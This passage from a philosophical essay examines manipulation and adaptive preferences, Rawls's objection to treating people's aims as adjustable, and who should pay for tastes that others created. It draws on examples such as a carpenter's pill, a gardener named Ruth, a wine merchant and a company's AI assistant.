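This turns the complaint about process back into a complaint about welfare, and it implies that Amélie's results only seem good. The view therefore faces the difficulty of choosing between old and new preferences, since the woman is glad of the affair once she is in love. It also seems too strong. A lonely man who insists that he wants no visitors, and then enjoys one, has surely had a better afternoon than he would have had alone, even if the visitor was wrong to come.

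Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves much of it. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. His notion of manipulation includes many of the small non-rational ways people calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. Sophie Gibert holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

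Gibert's view shows that the pill in the coffee is weaker evidence for the process view than it looks. Secretly putting a pill in someone's coffee is wrong even if the pill is a vitamin and changes none of their preferences. The example of the assistant is a better test because in it the company drugs nobody and says nothing false. Anyone who thinks the woman has a complaint apart from her loneliness must either find a right the company infringed or accept that distorting how someone forms their preferences is wrong in itself.

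### The fox and the grapes

Preferences can also form badly without manipulation. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster, who coined the term *adaptive preference* with the fox in mind, thought that this kind of change happens without the person being aware of it. Wanting what one cannot have is painful, and a mechanism like a drive relieves the pain by removing the want.

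Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately tries to change what she wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. In adaptation, people usually downgrade whatever is out of reach, and tend to do so more than they need to, while in character planning they try to better appreciate what is available. A man in a disappointing marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster thinks that someone who has deliberately shaped her wants to fit her options, and then satisfies them, can reasonably call herself free, unlike the fox.

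We can seldom observe how a want formed, so Elster tentatively proposes a test. When someone's options change, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she used to be indifferent between, but she should not reverse a strict preference. A fox who liked raspberries better than strawberries should still do so after giving up on the grapes. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than be free, and ranks being a prisoner last. These reversals suggest that the camp has shaped his wants. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, and Elster admits that he has no full definition of an autonomous want.

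Real adaptive preferences may be rarer than people think. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy. Her preferences haven't adapted, since she always ranked philosophy above law. Her preference is adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer.

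Colburn thinks that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, because the real explanation of the preference has to stay hidden from them. If the fox saw that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. Enoch disagrees that the fox lacks autonomy. He thinks the fox has responded to the wrong kind of reason, much like someone who tries to believe that the number of stars is even because he will be paid for believing it, but that an irrational preference can still be entirely one's own.

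### Preferences shaped by injustice

Enoch thinks injustice makes some adaptive preferences less than autonomous. His main example is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who prefers this arrangement. Enoch is a liberal and takes people's consent seriously, but he doesn't think the consent of the oppressed settles whether their treatment is acceptable.

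Enoch distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's own life, and the woman may well have that. *Nonalienation* is living by commitments that are really one's own. Many philosophers follow Harry Frankfurt in thinking that a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it. But this woman may endorse her preference wholeheartedly, and Enoch takes her endorsement as a sign of how deep the oppression goes. The problem also can't simply be what she prefers, because another woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, where nobody expected it of her, and her preference could be autonomous.

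Enoch therefore looks at how the preference was formed. If an injustice toward a person shaped her preference in the appropriate way, the preference is not fully autonomous. The more serious the injustice and the larger its part in shaping the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. The fox's preference passes this test because nobody wronged him. But if the grapes had been his and Aesop had taken them away, the fox's resulting indifference to grapes would not be autonomous.

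Much depends on what "in the appropriate way" means, as Enoch's own counterexample shows. Someone is kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano and little else. She comes to love playing, and still loves it after her release. An injustice caused this preference, yet it seems to be fully hers. Enoch answers that the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to her love of the piano, but concedes that he can't say exactly which causal links count.

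Another limitation matters more for influence by companies and individuals. To avoid circularity, Enoch requires the injustice to be something other than the assault on autonomy it is meant to explain. Drugging the carpenter meets this requirement, since it wrongs him in any case. But if the company behind the assistant has done the woman no other injustice, Enoch's account gives no reason to think her new preferences are less than autonomous. The account works best for oppressive societies, where the injustice is clear without considering people's preferences.

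Even in that case, it doesn't follow that others may override the woman's preference, because doing so would violate her sovereignty. And if she has chosen the best of the bad options an unjust society left her, taking that option away without changing the society only harms her further. For these reasons, Enoch keeps his political conclusions tentative.

### Who steers the change

Ammann proposes that a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it as it unfolds. This criterion doesn't depend on finding a prior injustice. Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps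 supplying and becomes obsessed within weeks.

The change is legitimate in Daniel's case and illegitimate in Elsa's, even if Elsa is now delighted with jazz, since the cult could have produced that delight too. Ammann puts Finley between them. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either. The system also serves a company's commercial interests and may encourage compulsive viewing. The woman with the assistant is in a similar position to Finley. Her case would seem more legitimate if she could easily see how her evenings were changing and tell the assistant to act differently.

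Children are a problem for this criterion, and Ammann names parenting and education as cases on which it still needs testing. The cello pupil did not choose her lessons, although she could have refused to practise. The criterion would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. Ammann accepts this drawback, arguing that giving up the requirement would risk much worse changes.

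The carpenter who knowingly swallows the pill begins the change himself but cannot stop it halfway, so Ammann's criterion gives some reason for concern. Suppose instead that the pill works slowly, over a year of daily doses, and that he keeps an antidote in the cupboard. He knows what each dose does, nobody is pressuring him, and every morning he decides to continue. Nothing seems wrong with this process. Someone who still thinks he is making a terrible mistake about his wife, his friends and his craft must therefore object to his willingness to give them up for greater satisfaction.

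## Rawls's objection to treating people's aims as adjustable

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls calls someone with the carpenter's willingness a *bare person*, someone who would give up any aim, attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. He was asking how a society should compare its citizens' advantages when it settles questions of justice, and he argued that one way of doing this assumes that citizens are bare persons. He was not thinking about pills or manipulators, and turning his argument into one against manipulation takes an extra premise that he did not supply.

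### A ranking that everyone shares

To compare how well off two citizens are, a society needs something that both care about in the same way. Rawls looks only at a few things that everyone presumably wants more of, which he calls primary goods. Another method comes from the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whose *Justice and Equity* (1997, the English translation of a 1971 book) starts from the claim that all people fundamentally have the same tastes. If two people's preferences seem to differ, something must cause the difference, and Kolm adds that cause to the list of things the preferences are about. Suppose a man loves opera because his mother sang, and his neighbour, whose mother didn't, can't stand it. They disagree about a night at the opera, but they may agree that it is worth more to someone whose mother sang than to someone whose mother didn't. Once every such cause is on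 the list, Kolm argues, everyone has the same ranking.

Rawls built his target from this idea and from a formulation by the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who did not accept the resulting theory himself. Rawls calls it *co-ordinal utilitarianism*. Like older forms of utilitarianism, it holds that the only good is the satisfaction of desires or preferences. But it assumes only that we can say which of two people is better off, not by how much. Its formula is

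w = u(x, y)

Here w is a person's overall well-being. The list x describes the person's circumstances, such as income, property, rights and opportunities. The list y describes the person, including their talents, skills, character traits, desires and final ends.

The same function u is meant to match every citizen's judgements. Arrow suggested that people could reach these judgements by extending ordinary sympathy. A rich man can easily judge that it would be better for the next dollar to go to a poor man than to himself. Someone with an incurable illness can still prefer to be healthy. The function extends such comparisons to whole lives, including the desires of the people who live them.

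Rawls then works out what citizens would be like if they really shared this ranking. If u places one person's total situation above another's, everyone would rather be the first person, complete with that person's ends and character. Everyone also has the same reason to raise w by changing y as by changing x. A woman could improve her position by earning more or by coming to want something else. Because the ranking guides people in choosing even their final ends, Rawls calls u a *shared highest-order preference function*. (It has nothing to do with the highest-order interests in exercising the two moral powers, despite the similar name.)

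The corresponding formula for justice as fairness is

g = f(x, p)

Here x lists only a person's primary goods, and g is an index of them. p stands for the features that citizens have as free and equal persons who can cooperate over a complete life. Rawls assumes that everyone has these features to a sufficient degree, so p is the same for all citizens. The formula doesn't include people's aims or their capacities for satisfaction.

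### The gardener

Rawls imagines a society with two groups. One group values gentleness, contemplating nature and caring for natural things, and the other values self-discipline, risk and competition. Suppose Ruth belongs to the first group and has spent thirty years restoring a walled garden. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ruth's present income | Twice that income |
|---|---|---|
| u, if she remains a gardener | 60 | 70 |
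| u, if she becomes a thrill-seeker | 75 | 85 |
| f, in either case | 40 | 55 |

Only the order of the u numbers is meaningful. They rank Ruth as a thrill-seeker on her present income (75) above Ruth as a gardener on twice that income (70). If she shared the highest-order preference and had to choose between the two, she would turn down the money and take up motorcycle racing. A government guided by u would have a reason to help her do so, and if changing her preferences cost less than doubling her income, it would have a reason to change them instead of raising her income.

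The index f rises when Ruth gets more money but stays at 40 when her aims change. It therefore gives nobody a reason to change her aims, but it also doesn't fall if somebody changes them.

Rawls would reject the first two rows of the table. He holds that the two ways of life are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common basis for ranking them. Ruth and the racer each judge the other's life by their own ends, and each may find the other's life distasteful. They can still live together on fair terms because agreement about justice is what unites their society.

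### Arrow's worry and Rawls's diagnosis

Arrow was also uneasy about this kind of comparison. He felt that reducing an individual to a list of qualities denied the person's individuality, though he admitted that he could not express the point well and was not sure he could defend it. Rawls agreed that something was wrong, but he thought the problem was what people must be like in order to share the ranking. They cannot be committed to any particular conception of the good, because they regard their own desires and abilities as things to adjust in order to rise in the ranking. They are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims". If Ruth were a bare person, she might still garden all her life, but only because she had found nothing more satisfying.

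Rawls thought that a person who treats all her ends as open to revision makes psychological sense only if hedonism is true. She needs some other basis for choosing among them, and a hedonist can use agreeable feeling. The economist Robert Sugden, in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, finds a similar thought in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls says there that a person who knows her own plan of life can judge whether it would be rational for her to acquire some of another person's traits and aims, but that she cannot evaluate the other person's whole situation, aims included, without relying on her own conception of the good.

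Sugden sides with Rawls but points out that this argument does not work against hedonistic utilitarians, who have a conception of the good to judge from and regard the amount of pleasure in a life as a matter of fact. A hedonist can accept that Ruth has to judge from some conception of the good, and say that she should judge by pleasure. The argument also has less force against anyone who thinks some things are valuable in every life. Against the hedonist, Rawls has to rely on how unattractive it is to be a bare person, and on the fact that citizens of a free society will never all agree on hedonism.

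### Does anyone have this preference?

There is also a technical reason to doubt that the shared ranking exists. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Kolm's method confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In one of Broome's examples, a person cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and cares more about comfort as she ages. At age t, we can represent her preferences by

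U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Suppose she has 20 units of comfort and 5 of excitement throughout her life. Using natural logarithms, U rises from about 2.2 at age 40 to about 2.7 at age 80. It would be a mistake to infer that she likes getting older. We could just as well divide the formula by t/100, which gives

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

At any given age, V ranks every combination of comfort and excitement as U does. Yet V falls from about 5.4 at age 40 to about 3.4 at age 80. Her preferences are about comfort and excitement, not age, so they don't determine whether the number rises or falls as she ages.

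The same problem affects Ruth's numbers. If u only represents what people prefer, the rise from 60 to 75 may be an accident of the formula, and it doesn't show that Ruth or anyone else prefers the change. Broome also writes that he would rather be an academic, even on an academic's pay, than a financial adviser, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Each knows that they would think differently in the other's place, but this does not give them a common ranking.

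This supports Rawls's claim that citizens share no such ranking, but it also gives preference utilitarians a reply. If they accept Broome's point, they never had a reason to want Ruth to become a thrill-seeker, because the comparison between 75 and 60 was meaningless. They would then need another way to compare people's well-being. Broome is sure that such comparisons are possible but thinks they must rest on something other than preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that preferences over whole situations, including the desires of the people in them, make more sense than critics had supposed, but still don't offer preference theories of well-being a promising way to make these comparisons.

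Kolm gives a different reply in a foreword written for the translation, where he explains that his function ranks happiness or satisfaction and was never about whom people would prefer to be. Some comparisons of happiness are beyond serious doubt, such as that a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 was less happy than a surfer on Malibu beach. On this reading, Ruth's rise from 60 to 75 is real, but it gives her a reason to change only if she cares more about her happiness than about her garden. Kolm mainly wants the ranking to identify the people who suffer most and help them first, which does not require anyone to regard their own aims as adjustable. The charge of creating bare persons applies to using the ranking to decide which aims to have, but has much less force against using it to find those in distress.

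### From a measure of welfare to a manipulator

We can now set out the argument, together with the steps that would turn it against manipulation.

1. If overall satisfaction is the only good, a person's aims matter to her good only through the satisfaction they bring.
2. So whenever different aims would bring more satisfaction, she has a reason to adopt them and drop her old ones, however devoted to those she is.
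3. Someone who lives by such reasons is a bare person.
4. Citizens are not bare persons. They are committed to particular ends and particular people, and a conception of justice should treat them accordingly.
5. So a society should not compare its citizens' advantages by their overall satisfaction.
6. Anyone who changes another person's aims merely because the new ones will satisfy her more treats her as a bare person, and it is wrong to treat someone as a bare person when she is not one.
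7. So it is wrong to change another person's aims merely because the new ones will satisfy her more.

Rawls's own argument ends at step 5. He criticises a way of comparing welfare and does not accuse anyone of manipulation. He concedes that he has only traced the consequences of utilitarianism and has not shown it to be false or incoherent. One of these consequences is political, since Rawls thinks it is easy to describe realistic societies in which protecting the basic liberties would not produce the most satisfaction. Those liberties are therefore safer where people recognise many different conceptions of the good.

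Step 6, the premise that extends the argument from the measure to the manipulator, has some appeal. If someone tells Ruth that she would be more satisfied as a racer, she can answer that satisfaction isn't why she gardens. Anyone who changes her anyway is acting on a reason she has rejected, in a matter that is hers to decide.

But Rawls gives grounds for doubting the step. He says people compare one another in different ways for different purposes. They choose birthday presents by what will please the recipient, doctors look at medical need, and teachers may look at effort. So a standard unsuitable for dividing income among citizens may be suitable between friends. Suppose a friend gives Ruth a parachute jump for her birthday, hoping she will get hooked and enjoy life more. The friend is thinking only of Ruth's satisfaction and hopes to change what she wants, but this is hardly wrong. Ruth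 keeps her garden and can decide for herself whether to jump again.

Step 6 also doesn't cover some of the worst cases. A zealot might drug the carpenter because he believes chess is the highest human calling. He doesn't care how satisfied the carpenter will be, so he doesn't treat him as a bare person in Rawls's sense. The company behind the AI assistant doesn't treat people that way either, because what it wants is revenue.

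A better premise is that it is wrong to make someone lose a commitment without giving proper weight to the fact that she holds it. This permits the birthday present but not what the zealot does. If the woman's greater satisfaction would not justify displacing her friendships, it is hard to see how advertising revenue could. Rawls's picture of people as committed to particular ends makes the revised premise plausible, but the premise doesn't follow from anything he says about measuring welfare, so someone could consistently reject both it and co-ordinal utilitarianism.

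### Which influences the argument condemns

On this version, the argument applies only to influences that disregard a person's existing commitments. The cello teacher adds something to her pupil's life without displacing anything the girl was devoted to. A neighbour who tells Ruth why she should give up the garden to look after her sick brother appeals to something she may already care about, and leaves her to weigh it. Rawls's remark about judging new aims from one's own plan of life allows for even drastic changes of this kind.

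The argument gives little protection to minor tastes, because a shopper who switches from one soft drink to another has usually lost nothing that she was committed to. The woman with the assistant has a stronger complaint if her dinners with friends expressed real loyalties than if they were only a way to pass the time. Young children have few settled commitments, so the argument barely applies to most of their upbringing.

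The argument also does not forbid the carpenter to take the slow pill by choice and become a bare person, because it is about how other people may treat him. If he has long believed that satisfaction matters more than anything else, then hedonism is his conception of the good, and the pill serves it. If instead he loves his wife, his friends and his craft more than he values being satisfied, he is giving up what he cares about most for something he cares about less. A friend could then tell him that he is making a mistake by his own standards.

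### Bad and unexamined attachments

Rawls's theory gives no weight to claims to pursue ends that violate justice. A man devoted to keeping another race out of his town cannot demand that the law accommodate this aim. This alone does not permit others to remove his devotion with drugs, because a person with no claim to pursue an aim can still have a complaint about how someone removed it. The appeal to commitment gives his complaint little support, so he would have to rely on his liberties or on his power to reconsider his aims.

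Rawls's argument also protects attachments that people have never examined. Ruth may garden only because her mother did, without ever asking whether it is worthwhile. Rawls lets people hold their ends in this way, so her commitment counts as much as one she had thought through. This is reasonable for Ruth, but harder to accept for the woman in Enoch's example who goes hungry for her husband and sons. By itself, the argument protects her devotion to her family as firmly as Ruth's commitment to gardening. Rawls can partly answer this by appealing to the woman's highest-order interest in being able to revise her aims. Helping her think about her situation serves that interest, but secretly giving her different desires does not.

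Not every strong desire expresses a commitment. Kolm observes that people regret some of their own tastes, wish they could enjoy cheaper things, and train themselves to lose old habits. A smoker who wants to be rid of his craving loses nothing he is loyal to when it disappears. The argument works only if we can tell cravings from commitments, and that is very hard with some people, such as a gambler who is proud of being one.

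### Can a preference utilitarian protect present aims?

A preference utilitarian may object that Rawls has attacked a needlessly crude version of the view. The economist John Harsanyi, whose theory Sugden examines, held that what is good for someone depends ultimately on their own preferences, corrected for false beliefs, careless reasoning and strong emotion. If Ruth knows all about racing and still prefers her garden, Harsanyi's principle seems to imply that she is better off remaining a gardener.

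It says this only if her present preferences are the ones that count, since after the change she would prefer racing just as clear-headedly. If we stipulate that present preferences count, Ruth ranks the gardener's life above the racer's, while the racer ranks them the other way round. Each is protected, but they no longer share the ranking that allowed society to compare them. Harsanyi needed all rational and fully informed people to agree on such comparisons, but Sugden, in a chapter of the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, finds no argument in Harsanyi's work that they would.

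The utilitarian could instead keep u but make it depend on a person's history as well. Everyone might agree that a life in which someone abandons thirty years of devotion is worse for that reason. Ruth's position as a racer might then fall from 75 to 55, below the 60 she has as a gardener. But a racer's life on twice the income might still score 65, which would give her a reason to switch. As on the mixed view of created preferences, enough satisfaction would outweigh the attachment.

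People leave marriages and careers for good reasons, so Rawls cannot reply that commitments should never give way. The difference is that Ruth could give up her garden out of love for her brother, whereas on the utilitarian view a large enough gain in satisfaction is a sufficient reason, whatever she loves. Many people would accept this about a garden, but far fewer about a marriage. A utilitarian who caps the weight of later satisfaction to protect marriages must explain why satisfaction is still the only good.

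Rawls's own index does not protect Ruth's preference for gardening either. If someone drugs her, he violates her basic liberties, which counts as a loss of primary goods. But suppose that years of clever motorcycle advertising turn her into a racer without infringing any liberty or damaging her ability to reconsider. Her index is 40 both before and after the change. Even if racing costs far more than gardening, her index stays at 40, and she has to pay for the motorcycles out of the same income.

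## Responsibility for one's aims, and who pays for tastes that others created

Rawls's reason for leaving Ruth to pay for her own motorcycles comes from his reply to Arrow, who had objected that a theory which looks only at people's incomes ignores their different needs and preferences. Rawls set illness and disability aside as a separate problem and addressed preferences. He imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. With equal incomes, the first is content and the second is miserable, but Rawls would give the second nothing extra.

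### Why the wine lover pays for his own wine

Rawls replied that people help form their own aims. Anyone who thinks equal incomes are unfair to the wine lover must show that it is unreasonable to hold him responsible for his tastes, and Rawls thought this meant seeing citizens as "passive carriers of desires". The bean eater has presumably adjusted his likes over the years to the income he could expect. It would be unfair to give him less now to spare the wine lover the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

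"Responsible" has a narrow meaning here. Arneson explains in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice* that it means society need not compensate people for the bad results of their conception of the good, and may not confiscate the good results. Holding people responsible for a love of wine in this sense does not imply that there is anything wrong with loving it.

Under what Rawls called a *social division of responsibility*, society must maintain the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and provide everyone with a fair share of the other primary goods. Citizens must then fit their aims to the share they can expect. A strong desire gives nobody a claim to more, just as religious toleration gives no weight to how strongly one person objects to another's faith.

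Rawls added that holding people responsible in this way is plausible only if there is a workable public way of comparing shares and citizens at least implicitly accept the ideal of the person behind the scheme. Citizens must also be able to regulate and revise their ends in light of the primary goods they expect to have.

### From fair shares to manipulation

An argument against some kinds of manipulation follows from that last assumption, although Rawls did not make it. An equal share is fair to the wine lover because he could have learned to want something cheaper, or still could. If someone destroys his ability to change his tastes, the same share is no longer fair to him. So anyone who undermines people's capacity to revise their ends undermines the fairness of their shares. The bean eater also loses his justification for refusing to help, which was that the wine lover should have adjusted.

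Unlike the argument from commitment, this one can apply even when the person has lost nothing he was devoted to, so it can cover a taste in drinks. But it counts only against influences that damage a person's capacity to revise his aims. If an advertisement gives someone a liking he could drop with a little effort, Rawls's assumption is still true. A small loss of the capacity may also make no difference, since Rawls requires only a sufficient degree of it.

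### An example with numbers

Suppose Asha and Ben each have a fair share of 100 a month, and both are content with plain food. A wine merchant secretly puts a compound in Ben's beans that makes every meal dull unless he drinks good wine with it. Whatever his income, Ben now needs 30 more a month to be as satisfied as before. He can't talk himself out of the taste, but a course of treatment costing 60 would remove it. The merchant makes 20 a month in profit on the wine.

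| Who pays | Asha has | Ben has | Ben is as satisfied as he used to be on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| The public (here only Asha) | 85 | 115 | 85 |
| The merchant | 100 | 130 | 100 |

In the second row, Asha gives Ben 15, which leaves them equally satisfied. In a country of millions, nobody would notice the cost, but it would still fall on people who had nothing to do with the merchant.

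As with Ruth's motorcycles, Rawls allows no extra income for a costlier taste, so under his usual rule Ben pays. But Rawls's reason for the rule doesn't fit this case, because foresight and self-discipline wouldn't have helped Ben. Rawls did not say who should pay instead.

Ripstein (2004) argues in *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort* that the division of responsibility must also govern relations between private parties, because it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for how his life goes while he bears costs that properly belong to someone else. Tort law lets people recover losses from those who wrongfully caused them, regardless of who is needy or who can best afford to pay. On this reasoning, the merchant should pay for the treatment, plus 30 for each month until it works, and Asha owes nothing. Ripstein was writing about injuries to people and property, so applying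 the idea to tastes is an extension. Zanitelli, in *Rawls y responsabilidad civil*, disputes the claim that Rawls's theory exempts private law from the principles governing distribution. If Zanitelli is right, the case for charging the merchant depends partly on how such a rule would affect everyone's shares.

### Dworkin, Cohen and Scanlon on what the public owes

Perhaps the merchant has gone bankrupt, or nobody can trace him. The question is then whether Asha and her fellow citizens owe Ben anything.

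In *Equality of Resources* (1981), Dworkin held that shares are equal when nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle of resources to their own. Ben has the same 100 as Asha, so he would not prefer hers. Dworkin generally would not compensate people for expensive tastes, but he made an exception for cravings, tastes that a person wishes he did not have because they interfere with what he wants from life. He treated cravings as handicaps and set the compensation by asking what insurance people would have bought against them. So if Ben hates his need for wine, the public owes him whatever that insurance would have paid.

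This is awkward in cases of manipulation. If the compound also makes Ben glad to be a wine lover, he no longer has a craving in Dworkin's sense and loses his claim. The merchant can therefore reduce what the public owes Ben by changing him more thoroughly. Dworkin might reply that Louis, his main example of someone with no claim, deliberately trains himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret, and that nobody instilled this taste in him against his will. But then a person's claim depends on whether he chose his taste, not on whether he is happy with it.

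The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, makes this criticism of Dworkin's theory as a whole. Cohen thinks egalitarians should compensate people for disadvantages that don't reflect their own choices, whether they lack resources or welfare. He describes Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can't help hating fishing, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. On this view, the public owes Ben help because he didn't choose his taste, but owes Louis nothing because he did. Cohen also thinks that someone who can overcome a disadvantage may ask for compensation instead of a cure only if the cure would cost more. Ben's treatment costs as much as two months of wine, so the public should offer to pay for the treatment.

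Cohen later adds the condition that the person would choose to be free of the disadvantage. A lover of expensive music meets it, because he would gladly have the same music for less. Someone whose religion requires a monument *because* it is expensive does not, since the expense is part of what he values. A man whom advertising had taught to want a wine for its high price would also fail the condition, because he wouldn't want the wine to be cheaper. He would have no claim to compensation under Cohen's amended principle, although he never chose to care about price. An advertiser who sells status can therefore impose costs on people that the public has no duty to compensate under this principle.

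In *Preference and urgency*, T. M. Scanlon (1975) rejects the idea that the strength of a person's claim depends on how much he wants something. Someone might go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but this doesn't give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help with food. Scanlon also denies that a person's claim to help in satisfying an interest depends on whether he took it up deliberately or drifted into it through chance encounters. An interest that can arise in either way is one he might never have had, which suggests that it is peripheral from an objective point of view, so the public doesn't owe Ben wine. Scanlon allows, however, that an interest's origin may matter when someone wants help in getting rid of it because it has become a crippling obsession, and this may give Ben a claim to the treatment.

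Cohen replies by comparing two people who have the same expensive and permanent interest. One developed it knowing exactly what it would cost, and the other acquired it unknowingly. Cohen thinks the second can ask for help as a matter of justice, while helping the first would be charity. This is persuasive in Ben's case, but it doesn't show that he should be given wine when treatment would be enough. In any case, Scanlon's claim is about what strangers owe, so it doesn't cover the merchant, who had a part in Ben's problem. Dworkin, Cohen and Scanlon can all consistently hold that the merchant should pay, and they disagree mainly about what should happen when he can't.

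### Nobody chooses their first tastes

Ben chose neither his taste for wine nor his taste for beans. The cello pupil will spend money on strings, lessons and better instruments for decades because her teacher taught her to love music. If Ben can make the merchant pay for his taste, it may seem that she can make her teacher pay for hers.

On Cohen's view, both Ben and the girl may have a claim on the public, since neither could have avoided acquiring the taste. Manipulation is then just one kind of bad luck, unless we add that the merchant exploited Ben, which Cohen counts as a separate injustice. A Rawlsian can distinguish the two cases more directly, because Rawls required only that people be able to revise their tastes, not that they have chosen them. The girl can still give up the cello her teacher introduced her to, but the merchant left Ben unable to give up the wine.

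But the ability to revise one's tastes also depends on things nobody chooses. A man who grew up in a chaotic home may find it much harder than Asha to live within his means. Cohen points out a tension in Rawls here. Rawls rejected effort as a basis for reward because good fortune influences how hard people try, and nobody can separate the two. Yet he held people responsible for the full cost of their tastes while claiming only that they have "some part" in forming them.

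Arneson considers setting a point at the start of adult life. Society must make up for unequal circumstances before that point, and afterwards people are fully responsible for their choices and for whatever changes their values. This rule is simple to apply, but it would hold the adult Ben responsible for the effects of what someone put in his beans. Cohen's suggestion that responsibility comes in degrees works better. The more relevant information a person had when he chose, the less he can complain about the result. Ben had no such information, while someone who had read a frank account of how a wine club works before joining would have had plenty.

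People may also be responsible for a taste without being responsible for its cost. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, describes Steve, who deliberately learns to prefer steak to hamburgers when each costs £2. The price of steak then rises unforeseeably to £10, and Steve can no longer change his taste. With £10 he can buy one steak, which gives him 10 units of welfare, while Harry, who likes hamburgers, can buy five and get 50. Knight reports that Cohen came to think responsibility for the expense is what matters, so on that view Steve has a claim even though he chose the taste.

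This is closer to what real sellers do than the drugged beans are. A merchant might offer cheap tastings until his customers can't enjoy a meal without his wine, and then double the price. The customers chose to come, and perhaps to become wine lovers, but not to pay double. Kaplow (2006) observes in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that choosing an expensive taste for oneself is irrational on the face of it. It is rational for the merchant to create one in his customers, though, because he profits from it.

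### Paying for permission to manipulate

Suppose the merchant pays Ben 30 every month. Ben is then as satisfied as he was before, and Asha has lost nothing. If the only complaint was about who bears the cost, the payment resolves it, so the argument may support compensation without supporting a ban.

Compensation might still end the practice, since the merchant pays 30 to earn 20. But if half of his victims never find out, he pays an average of 15 per victim and keeps 5. To deter him, a court would have to charge him more than Ben lost, and an argument about fair shares doesn't justify the extra charge.

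Ripstein would say that the payment is damages rather than a fee. In tort law, damages repair a wrong that the person had a duty not to commit. This is a good answer if we already know which influences are wrongs. A chef who invents a superb dish may leave her customers permanently dissatisfied with beans, but nobody thinks she owes them anything. Both the chef and the merchant have made other people's satisfaction more expensive. To say that only the merchant has put his costs onto someone else, we need a separate account of why his method is wrong, such as that he acted secretly or without Ben's consent.

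The case for prohibiting an influence is stronger when it damages people's capacity to revise their ends than when it only leaves them with a costly taste. An extra 30 a month buys Ben's wine, but it doesn't enable him to reconsider whether he wants a life organised around drinking. Rawls ranks this capacity above the satisfaction of particular aims and doesn't allow people to exchange their basic liberties for income, so a Rawlsian can refuse to let the merchant buy the right to damage it. If the merchant only gave people a slightly more expensive taste that they could drop, the argument may support only compensation.

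### Making people content with less

The argument is harder to apply to manipulation that makes tastes cheaper. Suppose Ben's employer puts him through a course that leaves him as content on 70 a month as he used to be on 100. Nobody has imposed a cost on him. He even seems to be a model citizen, since he has adjusted his aims to modest means.

The woman with the AI assistant may be in the same position. Games and short videos often cost less than hikes and dinners out, so she may well be spending less on her evenings now.

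Rawls does have an answer if someone then reduces Ben's share. Ben is entitled to 100 because of what citizens need, and his contentment doesn't change those needs. If society gives him only 70 because he won't complain, it wrongs him by withholding the other 30. Rawls also held that any agreement to give up a basic liberty is void, so a government can't train people to be indifferent to their right to vote and then take it away with their consent.

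A theory that equalises satisfaction gives the opposite result. Ben now needs 30 less than Asha, so the theory would give Asha 115 and Ben 85 of their joint 200. Asha would gain 15 from the manipulation. Cohen's position is in between. He would give a wheelchair to Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens, however happy the boy was without one. But he thinks it not unreasonable to expect Jude, who gets unusually high welfare from few resources, to accept somewhat less than the normal income. To keep Ben from losing money in the same way, Cohen would have to say that contentment an employer produced for its own purposes does not count as good luck.

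Rawls's answer protects Ben's share, but not his old wants. If he still gets his 100 and no longer cares about the last 30, he has lost no income. A Rawlsian could still object if the course taught him that people like him deserve little, because society owes its citizens the social bases of self-respect as well as money. That objection applies to the woman in Enoch's example, whose society teaches her that her hunger matters less than her sons', but not to Ben if he respects himself as much as before and just wants less.

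The hardest case for Rawls is one in which Ben reduces his own income. Arneson notes that people's incomes depend partly on the work they choose, which reflects their aims. Suppose Ben, now content with little, turns down a job paying 100 a month and stays with his employer for 70. The law guaranteed his liberties and the better job was open to him, so society seems to have done its part. The employer saves 30 a month, and under the division of responsibility the lower wage is Ben's to answer for. A Rawlsian can object only by showing that the course left Ben less able to reconsider what he wants.

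## What people would agree to without knowing their own aims

Anyone who objects to the employer's course on this ground has to explain why Ben's ability to reconsider his aims matters more than his contentment. The original position offers one explanation. The parties in it choose principles without knowing the aims of the people they represent, so they cannot protect particular aims, but they can protect people's freedom to hold, pursue and change aims of any kind.

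### From liberty of conscience to influence on preferences

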